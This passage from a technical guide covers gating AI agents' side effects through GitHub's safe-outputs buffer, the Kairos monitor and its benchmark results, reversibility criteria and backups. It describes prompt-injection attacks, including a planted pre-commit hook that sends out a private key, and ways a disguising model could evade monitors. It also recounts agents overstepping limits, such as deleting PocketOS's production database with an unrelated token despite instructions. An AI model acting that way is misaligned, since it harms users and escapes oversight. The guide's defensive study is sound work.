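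By default, everything in a GitHub Actions job shares the same access, so an agent there could read the keys and passwords that other programs use. In GitHub's *Under the hood*, the designers assume that an agent will try to read and write things it shouldn't, so they run it in a container with read-only access to the repository and no secrets. A separate proxy holds the key for the agent's own model and forwards the model calls.

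Suppose a lab has a workflow that looks for failing tests in its training code every night. It may open up to three pull requests per run. (A pull request proposes a change to the code, which people can review before they merge it into the main version.) One night, the agent finds a bug in `loader.py`. GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (2026) and GitHub's *Safe Outputs (Pull Requests)* set out how the fix reaches the repository:

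1. The agent edits `loader.py` in its container, runs the tests, and commits the fix to its local copy of the code.
2. It calls the tool `create_pull_request` with a title and a description. A small server next to the agent checks that the request has the right fields, adds it to a file, and replies "success." Nothing has changed on GitHub yet.
3. The agent exits. The workflow exports the agent's commits as a patch, a file that lists the changed lines, and stores the patch and the request for later jobs.
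4. A detection job gives the patch, the request and the original prompt to a second AI agent, which looks for leaked secrets, malicious code and policy violations. If it finds any, the workflow stops.
5. A job with write permission checks the request's type, the number of requests and their content.
6. The same job fetches the latest version of the code, applies the patch to a new branch, and opens a draft pull request. The lab's main code stays the same until someone merges the change.

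The checks on type, number and content follow fixed rules and don't use a model. The owner lists the kinds of write that an agent may request, and the job rejects any other kind. The job also counts the requests of each kind. If the agent asks for four pull requests when the limit is three, the job rejects all four, because carrying out only part of a batch could leave the repository in an inconsistent state. This can waste good work, but an agent can't flood a project with requests and get the first few accepted.

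The content checks remove recognizable secrets, redact links to domains outside the owner's list, and disable mentions that would notify people without permission. By default, a patch can change at most 100 files and be no larger than 1 MB.

The job has a stricter rule for some files. If the agent had also changed `requirements.txt`, which lists the outside packages the code needs, the job would have blocked the whole pull request, since a malicious package could run code on every machine that installs it. The same rule covers the repository's workflow files and agents' instruction files, such as `AGENTS.md`, because changes to those could affect what later agents do. An owner can relax the rule so that the job instead opens an issue for a person to review the change before any pull request is created.

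The job also has to handle changes other people made while the agent was working. If someone has edited a different part of `loader.py`, the job can usually combine the two sets of changes. If the edits conflict, it creates the pull request from the older version of the code, and GitHub shows the conflict for a person to resolve. The combined code may still not work even if it merges cleanly. By default, these pull requests don't start the repository's automatic tests, so a reviewer should make sure the tests run before merging.

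### What GitHub's checks can miss

The detection agent is the part that could catch a well-disguised attack, but it is also the least predictable. According to GitHub's *Security Architecture*, it normally runs on the same AI engine as the agent it checks, with different instructions, so malicious text that misleads one might mislead the other. The detection agent also has access only to the stored files, not the current state of the repository. Owners can add conventional scanners, such as a program that searches for passwords, which don't share these weaknesses.

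An owner can also set detection to warn instead of stopping the workflow. The system then handles each request according to how easily a person can review the result. It adds a prominent caution to a suspicious issue, comment or pull request. It turns a direct push to an existing pull request into a new pull request with a caution. It refuses actions that leave little to review, such as merging code, closing an issue or adding a label. Comments are the weak point, because anyone who can read a suspicious comment can copy any secret in it that the earlier filters missed.

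The numerical limits apply to each run separately, so a workflow that runs every hour and may open three pull requests each time could open 72 in a day. GitHub acknowledges that an agent can produce inappropriate content that looks legitimate and stays within every limit.

Buffered requests do not always go to a person for a decision either. GitHub's *Safe Outputs* includes an experimental request type that merges a pull request once certain policy checks pass. If an owner enables it, code from an agent can reach the main version without anyone reading it.

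The protection also depends on how the owner sets up the workflow. InfoQ's *GitHub Makes Agentic Workflows Generally Available with Isolation and Budget Controls* (2026) notes that the protection doesn't cover direct write permissions or custom jobs. An agent with a write token can bypass the buffer. A custom job receives the agent's buffered requests, but its author decides how to handle them and has to supply any checks.

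### Kairos and the decision to defer

Kairos works at a lower level than GitHub's buffer. The agent runs in a small virtual machine with three channels to the outside: one for files, one for the network, and a terminal through which the user gives the task and receives the answer. A reference monitor on the host machine sees everything that passes through these channels, whether it comes from a tool call or a script. The agent needs no changes, so Kairos can run closed-source agents.

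The monitor describes each crossing as an event:

e = (channel, direction, operation, object, content)

If the agent writes to `loader.py`, for example, the channel is "file," the direction is "out," the operation is "write," the object is the file's path, and the content is the new text. The events so far, in order, form a trace, written σ. When the agent produces a new effect eᵢ, the monitor computes

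δ(σᵢ₋₁, eᵢ) ∈ {release, refuse, defer}

Here σᵢ₋₁ is the trace up to that point. In words, the monitor looks at the new effect together with everything that crossed the boundary before it, and chooses one of three outcomes:

- **Refuse**, if one of the operator's rules forbids the effect.
- **Release**, if the values that steer the effect come from a trusted source and the target may receive the data.
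- **Defer**, in every other case.

Only the values that steer an effect, such as its destination, its recipient and the command it runs, have to come from a trusted source. Other content can come from elsewhere, because a task like summarizing a stranger's email requires using material from that email.

Suppose the operator trusts the user's instructions and has approved `board.example.org` for public data. The user asks the agent to post a test score there. The address comes from the user and the score is public, so the monitor releases the request. If a web page had told the agent to post the score to a different site, the monitor would defer the request because the address came from an untrusted source. It would also defer a request to post a private key to the approved site, because that site may receive only public data.

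A separate decision-maker, which Hempel and colleagues call the oracle, then releases or refuses each deferred effect. It can be a person, another program or, as in their tests, a language model. The oracle sees the user's task, the policy, the trace and the source of each value. It decides only what the policy has deferred and can't override a refusal. If the oracle model fails or gives an unreadable answer, Kairos refuses the effect.

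Waiting can provide evidence that wasn't available at first. In Hempel and colleagues' example, an agent setting up a repository reads an attacker's guide that tells it to install a pre-commit hook, a script that runs automatically before each commit. Many projects use such hooks legitimately, so refusing them all would block ordinary work. Kairos defers the decision and lets the agent continue with the hook in a staged copy. When the agent makes a commit, the hook runs and tries to send the user's private key to the attacker. The policy blocks that request, and the oracle, which now has evidence of what the hook does, discards the hook. A monitor that had to decide immediately could only have blocked the installation or left the hook in the repository.

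### Staged, stalled and blocking effects

How Kairos holds an effect depends on what the agent needs in order to continue.

| Effect | What happens while it waits | What the agent sees |
|---|---|---|
| Writing or deleting a file | Kairos makes the change in a separate layer | The changed files |
| Sending a request whose reply only confirms success | Kairos keeps the request at the boundary | A stand-in reply |
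| Fetching content from a server | The oracle decides before the request goes out | Nothing until the decision |

File changes are the easiest side effects to hold back. Kairos puts a writable layer over the user's working directory and shows the agent the two combined. If the agent deletes `data.csv`, the file disappears from the agent's view but remains in the real directory. Kairos applies the deletion to the real directory if it is released and discards it if it is refused.

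A network request is harder to hold because the recipient normally replies. Kairos's network proxy sorts requests by type. It can hold a request that changes something on a server and give the agent a stand-in reply. It doesn't invent replies to requests that fetch content, since the agent presumably needs the real page or file. Those requests still need to be checked, because an agent can put stolen data in the address of a page it requests.

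Once Kairos has held an effect, the agent's later actions may depend on it. For example, after staging a new configuration file, the agent might run a program that reads the file and writes ten others. Kairos therefore groups the held effect with those that follow and commits or discards them together. The prototype can keep only one group open at a time. If another effect needs holding, the agent has to wait until the oracle decides on the open group. The oracle also has to decide on any group still open at the end of the task.

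### How well Kairos worked

Hempel and colleagues tested Kairos on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 tasks in simulated banking, Slack, travel and office applications, and 629 attack cases in which material the agent reads during a task contains an attacker's instructions. They used GPT-4.1 as both the agent and the oracle. They also ran several earlier defenses, including Progent and CaMeL, and a strict version of Kairos that refuses every effect the normal version would defer. Progent checks tool calls against a policy that a model derives from the task. CaMeL has a model write a program from the user's request, then runs the program under rules about where data may go.

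| | Successful attacks | Tasks completed without an attack | Tasks completed during an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 47.0% | 82.7% | 59.8% |
| Kairos | 2.7% | 85.1% | 69.5% |
| Kairos, strict version | About the same as Kairos | 42.7% | 34.7% |
| Progent | 11.5% | 78.2% | 57.6% |
| CaMeL | 0.2% | 38.0% | 40.7% |

Kairos and the strict version without deferral both stopped nearly all the attacks, so the security in this test came mainly from the policy. But the policy alone approved too little for the agent to do its job, and letting the oracle decide the doubtful cases doubled the number of completed tasks. CaMeL stopped slightly more attacks than Kairos but completed fewer than half as many ordinary tasks. Kairos's small lead over the undefended agent on ordinary tasks probably means little, since the researchers ran each configuration only once.

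When there was no attack, the policy released 83% of effects directly and left the rest to the oracle, which wrongly refused only one. A person in the oracle's place would have had to decide about 17 of every 100 effects. That is far fewer than reviewing every effect, but still a lot for an agent that works all night.

Kairos was less effective against an attacker who could adapt. In AutoDojo, an extension of the benchmark, a model rewrites each malicious instruction over six rounds to get past the defense. These attacks succeeded 8.8% of the time against Kairos and 52.4% of the time against an undefended agent. The successful attacks placed instructions in a document that the user had told the agent to follow, and the oracle treated those instructions as the user's own. Hempel and colleagues expect that an attacker who knew how the oracle worked could do better, since this one learned only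 whether each attempt had succeeded.

On the real virtual machine, the monitor added about 1.9 milliseconds to each file operation and 1.2 milliseconds to each network request, which is negligible next to the time a model takes to respond. Calls to the oracle increased token use by 17.7% in ordinary runs and 33.6% under attack. A human oracle could also add minutes or hours of waiting.

But the attack results and the timing results come from different setups. AgentDojo's tools are simulated, so there was no virtual machine boundary to monitor. Instead, the researchers wrote an adapter that turned each tool call into an event, and their policy specified whether each tool's effect was reversible and which argument held the destination. The deployed monitor receives only file operations and network requests, which reveal less about what the agent is trying to do, so it might defer more effects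 or make more mistakes than the attack results suggest.

The benchmarks also contain no attacks made up of individually legitimate steps, so they don't show how often Kairos would catch something like the malicious hook. Deferral should help most against such attacks.

### What Kairos assumes

Hempel and colleagues assume that the monitor and host work, that there is no unmonitored channel, and that the company providing the agent's model can be trusted. The monitor records traffic to that company but always lets it through. An operator could remove the need to trust the company by running the model inside the virtual machine.

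Kairos's threat model excludes attacks that break out of the virtual machine, hidden signals such as messages in the timing of requests, and attempts to make the system unavailable. It also excludes harm from the agent's written answer. If the agent tells its user to run a dangerous command and the user runs it on another computer, Kairos cannot hold back the effect.

Choosing the right effects to release requires a stronger assumption, that the agent doesn't deliberately disguise data. The monitor can't see inside the agent, so it compares the values in each effect with values that the agent read earlier, ignoring differences in capitalization and spacing. If an agent encoded a private key as a different string and sent it to a site that the policy had approved for public data, the monitor would find no match and release the request. The assumption is reasonable for an agent that naively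 follows a stranger's instructions, but not for a model that is trying to deceive its overseers.

### Work that depends on a held effect

When the oracle refuses an effect, Kairos can discard staged files, but the agent's context may still contain a stand-in reply that reports success. Kairos therefore tells the agent which effects it withheld and that the rest of the task continues. The agent then has to work out which of its later steps no longer make sense.

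This problem appeared in AgentDyn, a benchmark of 60 open-ended tasks in which an agent must work out what to do as it goes. During attacks, the agent with Kairos completed 37.1% of the tasks, compared with a published 55.5% for an undefended agent, but Kairos reduced successful attacks from 37.8% to 1.7%. Tasks kept 90% of their usefulness when they continued past one held effect, but only 62% when they continued past two or more.

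Long tasks are likely to be delayed most, because each approval from the oracle covers only one effect. A later effect that uses the same untrusted value has to wait for its own approval. Hempel and colleagues suggest that one approval could cover related effects with the same destination, which would reduce the waiting but give the agent more freedom after a single decision.

In GitHub's design, the agent has already exited by the time a change is refused, so the refusal can't confuse it, but it also can't fix the problem. If the job rejects the `loader.py` pull request because of an unnecessary change to `requirements.txt`, someone has to correct the patch or run the workflow again.

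Other requests from the same run may also make sense only if the pull request succeeds, such as a request to post a comment saying that the bug now has a fix. GitHub cancels such a comment if creating the pull request fails. For other combinations, GitHub lets the agent state that one request depends on another, and a dependent request fails if its prerequisite does. This doesn't reverse anything that has already succeeded, so a run can still leave a planned change partly made.

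### Replies that nobody can fake

A stand-in reply works when the real one would be predictable. GitHub can handle one slightly harder case, in which the agent wants to create an issue and then refer to it in a comment. The agent doesn't know the issue's number yet, so it uses a temporary label, which the later job replaces with the real number.

That approach doesn't work if the agent needs to use the result immediately. An agent that asks a cloud service for a new machine may need the machine's address to install software on it, and an invented address would be useless. The system then has to either make the agent wait for a decision or let the request through.

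*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that lets some effects through early if it can reverse them. It sorts effects into bufferable, reversible and irreversible ones. Bufferable and irreversible effects wait until the whole group is ready. A reversible effect, such as creating the cloud machine, can happen earlier and give the agent a real reply. If the group fails, the system tries to compensate, for example by deleting the machine. But the machine costs money in the meantime, and other people or programs might start to rely on it.

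GitHub's approach is often the simplest for queued jobs. A training script rarely needs a reply from outside, so a runner can block its network access and have it write its outputs and a list of any further side effects to carry out to its own folder. The runner checks the list after the job ends, so no GPUs sit idle waiting for the check.

### Changes during the wait and after release

A held side effect can become wrong if the world changes before its release. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that plans to promote a data snapshot after reading that the snapshot has passed validation. If a new validation fails before the promotion takes effect, the promotion is no longer safe.

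The simplest protection is to compare version numbers and refuse the promotion if the snapshot's record has changed. But a routine audit entry also changes the version number, so this check would refuse some snapshots that are still fit to use. Checking whether the snapshot is still eligible for promotion is more precise, though it requires the designer to list every condition that matters, and a missing one could let an unsafe change through. If an operator can't list them with confidence, the version check is the safer choice, despite the unnecessary refusals.

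The user's wishes may also change during the wait. *Cordon* (2026), another design for grouping an agent's actions, checks each group just before release against the user's current intent, the agent's authority and the policy. It also requires that every external effect is still waiting and that local files can be restored.

*Cordon* can return local data to its earlier state, but once an email or a payment has gone out, the system can only record the action or try to compensate for it. Some services allow certain mistakes to be undone, for instance through soft deletion, which keeps deleted items recoverable for a time. If a service has no such feature, the check before release is the last chance to prevent harm.

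## Which side effects need a gate, starting with changes to data

At every gate, someone has to review the request and the agent may have to wait. Reviewers who see too many harmless requests also stop reading them closely. The operator therefore has to decide which kinds of side effect are worth holding for review, preferably before the agent starts work.

### Four criteria

The first question is whether anyone can undo the effect. Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, sort agents' actions into four classes. Reading a file changes nothing. Creating a file is reversible, because deleting it restores the earlier state exactly. Booking a ticket is compensable, because the agent can cancel it for a fee. Deleting the only copy of some data is irreversible. *POLAR* (2026), which describes a system for screening agents' tool calls, uses a graded score instead of fixed classes.

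The same action can belong to different classes in different places. Deleting a file is reversible only if a copy exists, and even a copy may not be enough. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three conditions for exact restoration: a full record of the earlier state must exist, the actor must already have the authority to write that state back without another person's help, and no outsider can have seen or acted on the changed state. A backup can restore a price list that an agent published by mistake, but customers may already have placed orders at the wrong prices.

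An effect's reach also matters. A wrong setting in the agent's own folder spoils one experiment, but the same setting in a file that a whole lab uses can spoil everyone's.

How long an error goes unnoticed also matters. A lab would notice a missing database within minutes, but if a script mislabels 2% of a training set, the lab might not find out until months later, after it has trained several models on the data and the last good backup has expired.

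Finally, it matters whether the user asked for the action. Anthropic reviewed Claude Code sessions that its safety systems had flagged and graded them on two scales. One measured harm from 0 to 10, with overwriting a scratch file at 0, deleting rows from a production database at 7, and leaking a company's entire source code at 10. The other measured how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Deleting a table is ordinary work if the user named the table, but probably a mistake if the agent decided to do it on its own. A broker should look for the request in the user's own messages, because an agent that has misread its task will also misreport what the user wanted.

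The table below applies these criteria to some common side effects, roughly from least to most in need of a gate.

| Side effect | Can anyone undo it? | What it reaches | When an error shows | Sensible default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scratch files in the agent's folder | Yes, by running the job again | The agent's own task | At the next step | No gate |
| A new version of a dataset, with the old one kept | Yes, by going back to the old version | Nobody, until someone uses it | At first use | No gate |
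| Changes to a shared dataset in place | Only from a copy | Everyone who uses the data | Perhaps after weeks | Automatic limits and a snapshot, or a person |
| Stopping other people's jobs | Partly, from checkpoints | The owners of those jobs | Within hours | A person |
| Deleting production data | Only from a backup that the deletion doesn't reach | A company's customers | Within minutes | A person, and a delay before the deletion becomes final |
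| Granting permissions | The grant, but not what someone did with it | Everything the permission covers | Perhaps never | A person |
| Changing the broker's rules, limits or logs | The setting, but not the actions it let through | Every gate at once | Perhaps never | The agent can't request it |

Granting permissions ranks high among the side effects that need a gate, even though revoking a permission takes seconds. In one case inside Anthropic, someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing information, and it chose a role with full administrative control of the cloud account. Auto mode's classifier caught the mismatch. If it hadn't, whoever received the role could have accessed everything else in the account, and no error message would have revealed the problem.

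The broker's own settings come last because an agent that could raise its own limits or add itself as an approver could bypass every other gate.

### An illustrative rule

Rough numbers can help when the criteria point in different directions. The rule below is only an illustration, and most of its inputs are invented. An operator gates a class of actions when

p × d × L > c

Here p is the chance that an action in the class is harmful, d is the chance that the gate catches a harmful action, L is the unrecoverable loss from a harmful action, and c is the cost of one review. The left side is the average loss the gate prevents each time it holds an action. L is small for effects that are easy to undo and large for effects that reach many people. Slow detection also raises L, because damage accumulates and backups expire. Actions that nobody asked for have a higher p.

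Suppose that 1 in 10,000 deletions of production data is a mistake, that each mistake costs $1,000,000, and that a review costs $2 (two minutes of someone's time at $60 an hour). Without a gate, the expected loss is $100 per deletion. The operator could use two rates that Anthropic measured for d, 13.6% for people answering permission prompts and 89% for its classifier.

| Loss prevented per review | d = 0.136 | d = 0.89 |
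|---|---|---|
| L = $1,000,000 | $13.60 | $89.00 |
| L = $500 | $0.007 | $0.045 |

A $2 review is worth its cost when $1,000,000 is at stake, even if the reviewer misses most mistakes, but not when $500 is at stake, even with the better reviewer. The break-even loss is about $147,000 for d = 0.136 and about $22,500 for d = 0.89, so between those amounts the decision depends on who or what does the checking. At L = $500, a classifier with d = 0.89 would be worth using if each check cost less than about 4 cents.

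The hardest input to estimate is p. An operator who has seen 1,000 deletions without a mistake can be 95% confident only that p is below about 3 in 1,000, which is thirty times the figure used here. It is safer to start with a gate and remove it once there are enough records. L should include losses to other people, such as a company's customers, and if a $1,000,000 loss would bankrupt a business, it should set L above $1,000,000. The value of d can also change, because people tend to catch less as the number of prompts grows, so a gate on a trivial action can weaken the gates on serious ones.

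### How many actions are irreversible

If agents rarely do anything irreversible, it is practical to hold every such action. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) analyzed 998,481 tool calls drawn at random from the company's public API. Only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

At that rate, an agent that makes 1,000 tool calls overnight would make about 8 irreversible ones, few enough for one person to read carefully the next morning. At $2 per review, checking those 8 would cost $16, compared with $2,000 for checking every call.

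The estimate has several limits. Claude classified the calls, and privacy rules prevented the researchers from checking the underlying data by hand. They often couldn't tell whether an action was real or part of a test. The sample covers one company's models in late 2025 and early 2026, and almost half of the calls came from software engineering. The estimate counts calls rather than tasks, so long coding sessions with hundreds of small edits weigh heavily. A customer service agent might send an email in every conversation, so its share could be far above 0.8%.

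The share also depends on the definition. Zhai and colleagues would call a sent email compensable, because the sender can send a correction. Waghmare and Sufi put any intended disclosure to outsiders in their most severe class, because nobody can make the recipient forget it.

Waghmare and Sufi's own gate held calls for approval much more often. They sorted 536 tools that connect to agents through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard, into five classes, from R0 (changes nothing) to R4 (effects like disclosure). About 62% were R0 and 21% were R4. They then replayed recorded runs from two benchmarks through a gate that held any call that wasn't exactly reversible and also checked for data leaving after the agent had read something. In 1,209 runs without an attack, it would have held 1,904 of 8,761 calls, or about 22%. These runs were mostly short tasks meant to change a booking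 or an account, so the figure is probably too high for a coding agent.

Ratings like these also involve a lot of judgment. When Sufi reviewed 148 of them with an AI model's help, only 75 matched the original class, and 67 of the others were more severe. Tools often come with their own labels, such as "read-only" or "destructive," but these would have led to a different class for 118 of the 481 tools that could be compared. An operator should check at least the ratings of the tools its agents use most, and hold calls to any unrated tool.

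An operator can't work out how many gates it needs from the 0.8% figure, because irreversibility isn't the only reason for a gate. A permission grant can be reversed but may still need a gate, and a single call can start a script that makes thousands of changes. Still, the estimate suggests that most of an agent's work can go ahead without anyone's approval.

### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental businesses use for reservations, payments and customer records. On April 24, 2026, Cursor, a coding agent running on Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's production database. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, published an account the next day, titled *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

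The agent was working in a test environment when it ran into a credential that didn't match. It decided to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of disk storage, at the company's cloud provider, Railway. It needed a token to do this and found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains. The agent sent one request with it, and nine seconds later the database and the backups listed for it were gone.

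The agent was under written instructions not to run destructive commands unless the user asked for them. When Crane demanded an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment. That may be right, but a model's later explanation of its own behavior is weak evidence of the cause.

This request clearly needed a gate by the four criteria. It was irreversible according to Railway's documentation, it affected every PocketOS customer, and nobody had asked for it. The only favorable point is that people noticed at once.

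Press accounts differ on whether the data was recovered, mainly because they were written at different times. Crane first posted that PocketOS had restored a three-month-old backup and lost everything since, which was true at the time. Techzine reported that the company could not fully recover its data, and an AI-generated summary, OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), lists significant data loss. As late as May 4, Chandler (2026) wrote in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* that the database had been restored from the old backup, although the same article quotes Railway as saying it had restored the data.

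The later accounts are right. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, cites Crane and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, who agree that Railway restored the data within 30 minutes of Cooper getting involved. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) describes the recovery as apparently complete. PocketOS's customers therefore had more than 30 hours of disruption but, as far as anyone has reported, no permanent loss of the database. Railway told Chandler that much of the delay occurred because a support engineer thought someone else was handling the case.

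The backups have caused similar confusion. Crane complained that Railway kept them on the same volume as the data. Railway's engineer Mahmoud Abdelwahab replied, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, that the company also keeps "disaster backups" at another site in case a data center fails. Both statements can be true, because the deletion removed the customer's own backups, or at least made them look unavailable, and customers couldn't see or restore the disaster backups themselves.

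PocketOS could not have counted on those copies. Eleven days earlier, another customer had deleted the wrong volume with the same API call and asked for help on Railway's forum. A Railway employee replied in that thread, *Postgress volume lost* (antjanlaban, 2026), that the deletion was immediate and permanent. An operator estimating L should include only the recovery methods that it controls or that its provider has promised.

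### Tokens and delayed deletion

The agent sent its command to Railway's API with a valid token, but the token's permissions were too broad. The legal commentary on Mondaq wrongly describes the command as unauthenticated.

Crane wrote that every Railway token has full access. Abdelwahab disagrees and lists narrower kinds, including tokens for a single project. According to Railway's *Public API*, a project token works in only one environment, so a token for the test environment would probably have failed to delete the production volume. But these tokens don't restrict what an agent can do within their scope. In *Recommended way to work with Railway through AI Agents*, a user called dimau asked for a read-only token and learned that Railway has none. The reply suggested instructing the agent to ask before doing anything destructive, the same safeguard that had failed at PocketOS.

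Other services do limit operations. Snowflake's *Restricted Session Scope for agents (General availability)* (2026) describes a limit on what an agent can do for a user of the company's data platform. The limit applies only while an agent is active and never adds to the user's own permissions. An administrator could let analysts delete tables themselves without letting their agents do it. If an agent never needs to delete tables, removing its permission is better than adding a gate, because there is nothing to review.

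Railway's main response was to delay deletions. Its dashboard already used soft deletion, which gave users 48 hours to recover a volume, but the API deleted volumes immediately. Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026) announced on May 1 that the API now also waits 48 hours before deleting a volume. Abdelwahab adds that the company delays deleting the volume's backups.

This changes the result of the illustrative rule. Suppose a soft-deleted database costs a company $10,000 in disruption before someone restores it, instead of $1,000,000. With p still at 1 in 10,000, a gate prevents $0.14 of loss per deletion at d = 0.136 and $0.89 at d = 0.89. Both are less than the $2 cost of a review, so the review is no longer worthwhile. An undo feature can therefore replace a person's approval whenever the remaining loss is small enough. Zhai and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from theory. They argue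 that once an agent has done something irreversible, no better plan or model can remove the loss, so the remedy is to make the tools' effects reversible.

However, someone has to notice the deletion within 48 hours. If an agent deletes a volume at 5 p.m. on a Friday, the deletion becomes final at 5 p.m. on Sunday, before anyone returns to the office. An operator who relies on soft deletion needs an alert that reaches a person at the weekend, or a longer delay. The agent's credentials also mustn't allow it to finalize the deletion early. The delay covers only deleted volumes, so data that an agent could erase by connecting to the database and emptying a table needs a different protection.

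### Snapshots and backups

A snapshot records data at one moment, and restoring it returns the data to that state. Most storage systems keep only the parts that have changed since the previous snapshot, so frequent snapshots can take up little space.

In Waghmare and Sufi's design, an action can move into a class that needs no approval if the system saves a snapshot of the earlier state and confirms the save before the action starts. If the save fails, the action returns to its stricter class. This exemption covers only changes that the snapshot can reverse. For example, if updating a customer's record triggers an automatic email, restoring the record doesn't recall the email.

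Restoring a snapshot can destroy data. Suppose an agent edits a shared document at noon, a colleague adds a paragraph at one o'clock, and someone notices the agent's mistake at two. Restoring the snapshot taken before the agent's edit removes both the mistake and the colleague's paragraph. Waghmare and Sufi tested three ways of restoring small text files in this situation. The first restored the whole file and erased the later work every time. The second restored the file only if nobody had changed it since the agent did. The third compared the file before the agent's edit, after it, and after the later work, then removed only the agent's edit. This worked when the two edits were in separate paragraphs, but when they overlapped, someone else had to decide what to keep.

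They found the same danger in a database. An agent created a table, and another user added a row to it. Deleting the table returned the database to its state before the agent acted, but also deleted the user's row. A test that only compares those two states would count this as a perfect recovery.

Snapshots also expire. Railway keeps daily ones for 6 days, weekly ones for about a month and monthly ones for about three months. If a lab notices a labeling error after 10 days, every remaining daily snapshot contains it, and the newest clean weekly snapshot may be up to 7 days older than the error. Restoring that snapshot could discard up to 17 days of other people's changes.

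Point-in-time recovery reduces this problem by keeping a continuous log of changes as well as periodic copies. Railway's guide *Back Up and Restore Postgres* describes a version that can restore a Postgres database to any moment in roughly the last four weeks. It builds the restored database next to the live one, so staff can copy back only the damaged rows without overwriting later work.

None of this helps if the same action can destroy both the data and its backups. Railway's *Backups* still warns that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. Its Postgres guide therefore recommends regular exports to separate storage, the only one of its three backup methods that survives the deletion of a volume or project. If the export runs at 3 a.m. each day, a deletion at 5 p.m. loses 14 hours of changes. The export should go to another account, using a credential that can add files but not delete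 them, because a token as broad as the one at PocketOS might otherwise give access to the copies too.

People often recover data an agent has deleted from a copy the agent hasn't touched. In November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* reported that William Baude of the University of Chicago had asked Claude to update page numbers in old lecture notes. Claude deleted a year of notes and the current syllabus, and Baude recovered the files through Dropbox.

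An untested backup may be incomplete or too slow to restore. Railway's guide recommends practicing on a spare database and recording how long the restoration takes and how old the copy is. After a Claude Code agent deleted the production database of the education site DataTalks.Club, the software developer Alexey Grigorev began testing restorations daily, as Chandler describes. He made two other changes outside the agent, storing backups in more places and turning on deletion protection, which blocks deletion of a cloud resource until someone turns the setting off.

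A snapshot can replace approval if the broker made it just before the change, the agent can't delete it, it will be kept for longer than an error is likely to go unnoticed, and someone has practiced restoring it. The change must also stay inside the system until someone has had a chance to check it. A shared research dataset can usually meet these conditions. In a live customer database, however, other programs may act on a wrong value within seconds, so a person should still approve large or unusual changes.

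### Append-only storage

Append-only storage goes further than snapshots, because it lets an agent add data but never change or delete existing data. Suppose `clean.py`, a script that removes duplicate records, reads version 4 of a dataset of reviews. Ordinary write access would let the script overwrite version 4, but with append-only access it can only save its result as version 5, and the lab's other jobs continue to use version 4. If the script removed the wrong records, the lab can ignore version 5 and doesn't need to restore anything.

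A job that saves a new version of the data and leaves the old one intact doesn't need a person's approval. The gate should come later, when someone tells other jobs to use the new version, because that is when the change starts to affect other people. The reviewer can also judge the change more easily at that point by comparing two complete versions. But if other jobs automatically read the newest version, saving one has the same effect as overwriting the old data, so the gate has to come before the save.

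Old versions take up space, so the agent needs a storage limit, and a separate process has to delete versions that nobody needs. Privacy law can also require a company to erase a person's records from every version. The agent shouldn't have permission to do either kind of deletion, since anyone who can delete old versions can remove the protection they provide.

### Dry runs and row limits

Some changes have to happen in place, such as updating stock levels in a shop's database. A dry run reports what such a change would do without making it. For a deletion, it might give the number of matching rows and show ten of them.

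A dry run alone doesn't remove the need for approval, because someone still has to look at the report, but it makes approval quicker and more reliable. "Delete 140,000 of 200,000 reviews" is much easier to judge than the code that would delete them. But the data can change between the dry run and the real run, and the agent could submit a different command the second time.

A broker can avoid both problems by combining the dry run with a row limit:

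1. It opens a transaction, a group of database changes that take effect together or not at all.
2. It runs the deletion inside the transaction and counts the affected rows.
3. If the count is within the limit, it commits the transaction, and the rows disappear for everyone.
4. If the count is over the limit, it cancels the transaction, so the rows stay, and sends the request to a person with the count and a sample.

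Suppose a lab expects about 1,500 duplicates among its 200,000 reviews and sets a limit of 2,000 deletions. If `clean.py` finds 1,480, the deletion goes ahead. If a bug makes the script compare only the first word of each review and it marks 140,000 as duplicates, the broker cancels the deletion. The broker shouldn't keep the transaction open while it waits for an answer, because open transactions can block other people's work.

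Limits of this kind could have stopped some real accidents. TechRadar's *'I broke something'* describes a developer whose agent had to rebuild a test copy of some files. The copy contained 614 junctions, which are Windows folders that point to another location, in this case the developer's working files. The agent's cleanup followed them and deleted about 55,550 files in under two minutes, when it should have deleted only about 7,300. It also deleted the stored history in the local Git repository, so Git could not recover the contents of thousands of files, though it could still list their names.

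A limit of 10,000 files would have caught this if the check had counted the files before the cleanup deleted any, and had followed the junctions as the cleanup did. A preview that counted each junction as one item would have shown a harmless-looking total.

A similar error almost happened on one of Anthropic's clusters. In a long session, Claude tried to kill processes in about two thousand pods, which are small groups of containers, and queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of GPUs. Auto mode's classifier flagged the commands before they ran. A limit on how many pods an agent can act on would also have held them, and it wouldn't have required judging what Claude was trying to do. A rule that an agent can stop only the jobs it started would have held them too, and a queue runner can enforce that rule from its own records.

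The cost would have depended on the jobs' checkpoints. If 400 GPUs had each lost an hour of work, the loss would have been $1,396 at the price used earlier. At d = 0.89, reviewing such commands at $2 each is worth the cost if more than about 1 in 620 is a mistake. Mass deletions that nobody asked for are surely mistakes more often than that, so a gate makes sense even though the loss is fairly small.

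A row limit can replace a person's approval when the rows are similar, each is worth little, and those within the limit are backed up. The broker should count changes over a whole day as well as per request, because an agent could otherwise delete 140,000 rows in 70 batches of 2,000. Commands that remove a whole table or volume don't report a row count, so the broker should always hold them. The broker also can't assume that a command beginning with `SELECT`, the usual word for reading data, changes nothing. Waghmare and Sufi point out that such a command can call functions that do more than read.

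The number of rows is also a poor measure of their importance. A table of exchange rates or user permissions may have only thirty rows, but one wrong value could affect every payment or account. For tables like these, the limit should be zero, so that a person sees every change.

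## Gates on promoting models and sending material outside

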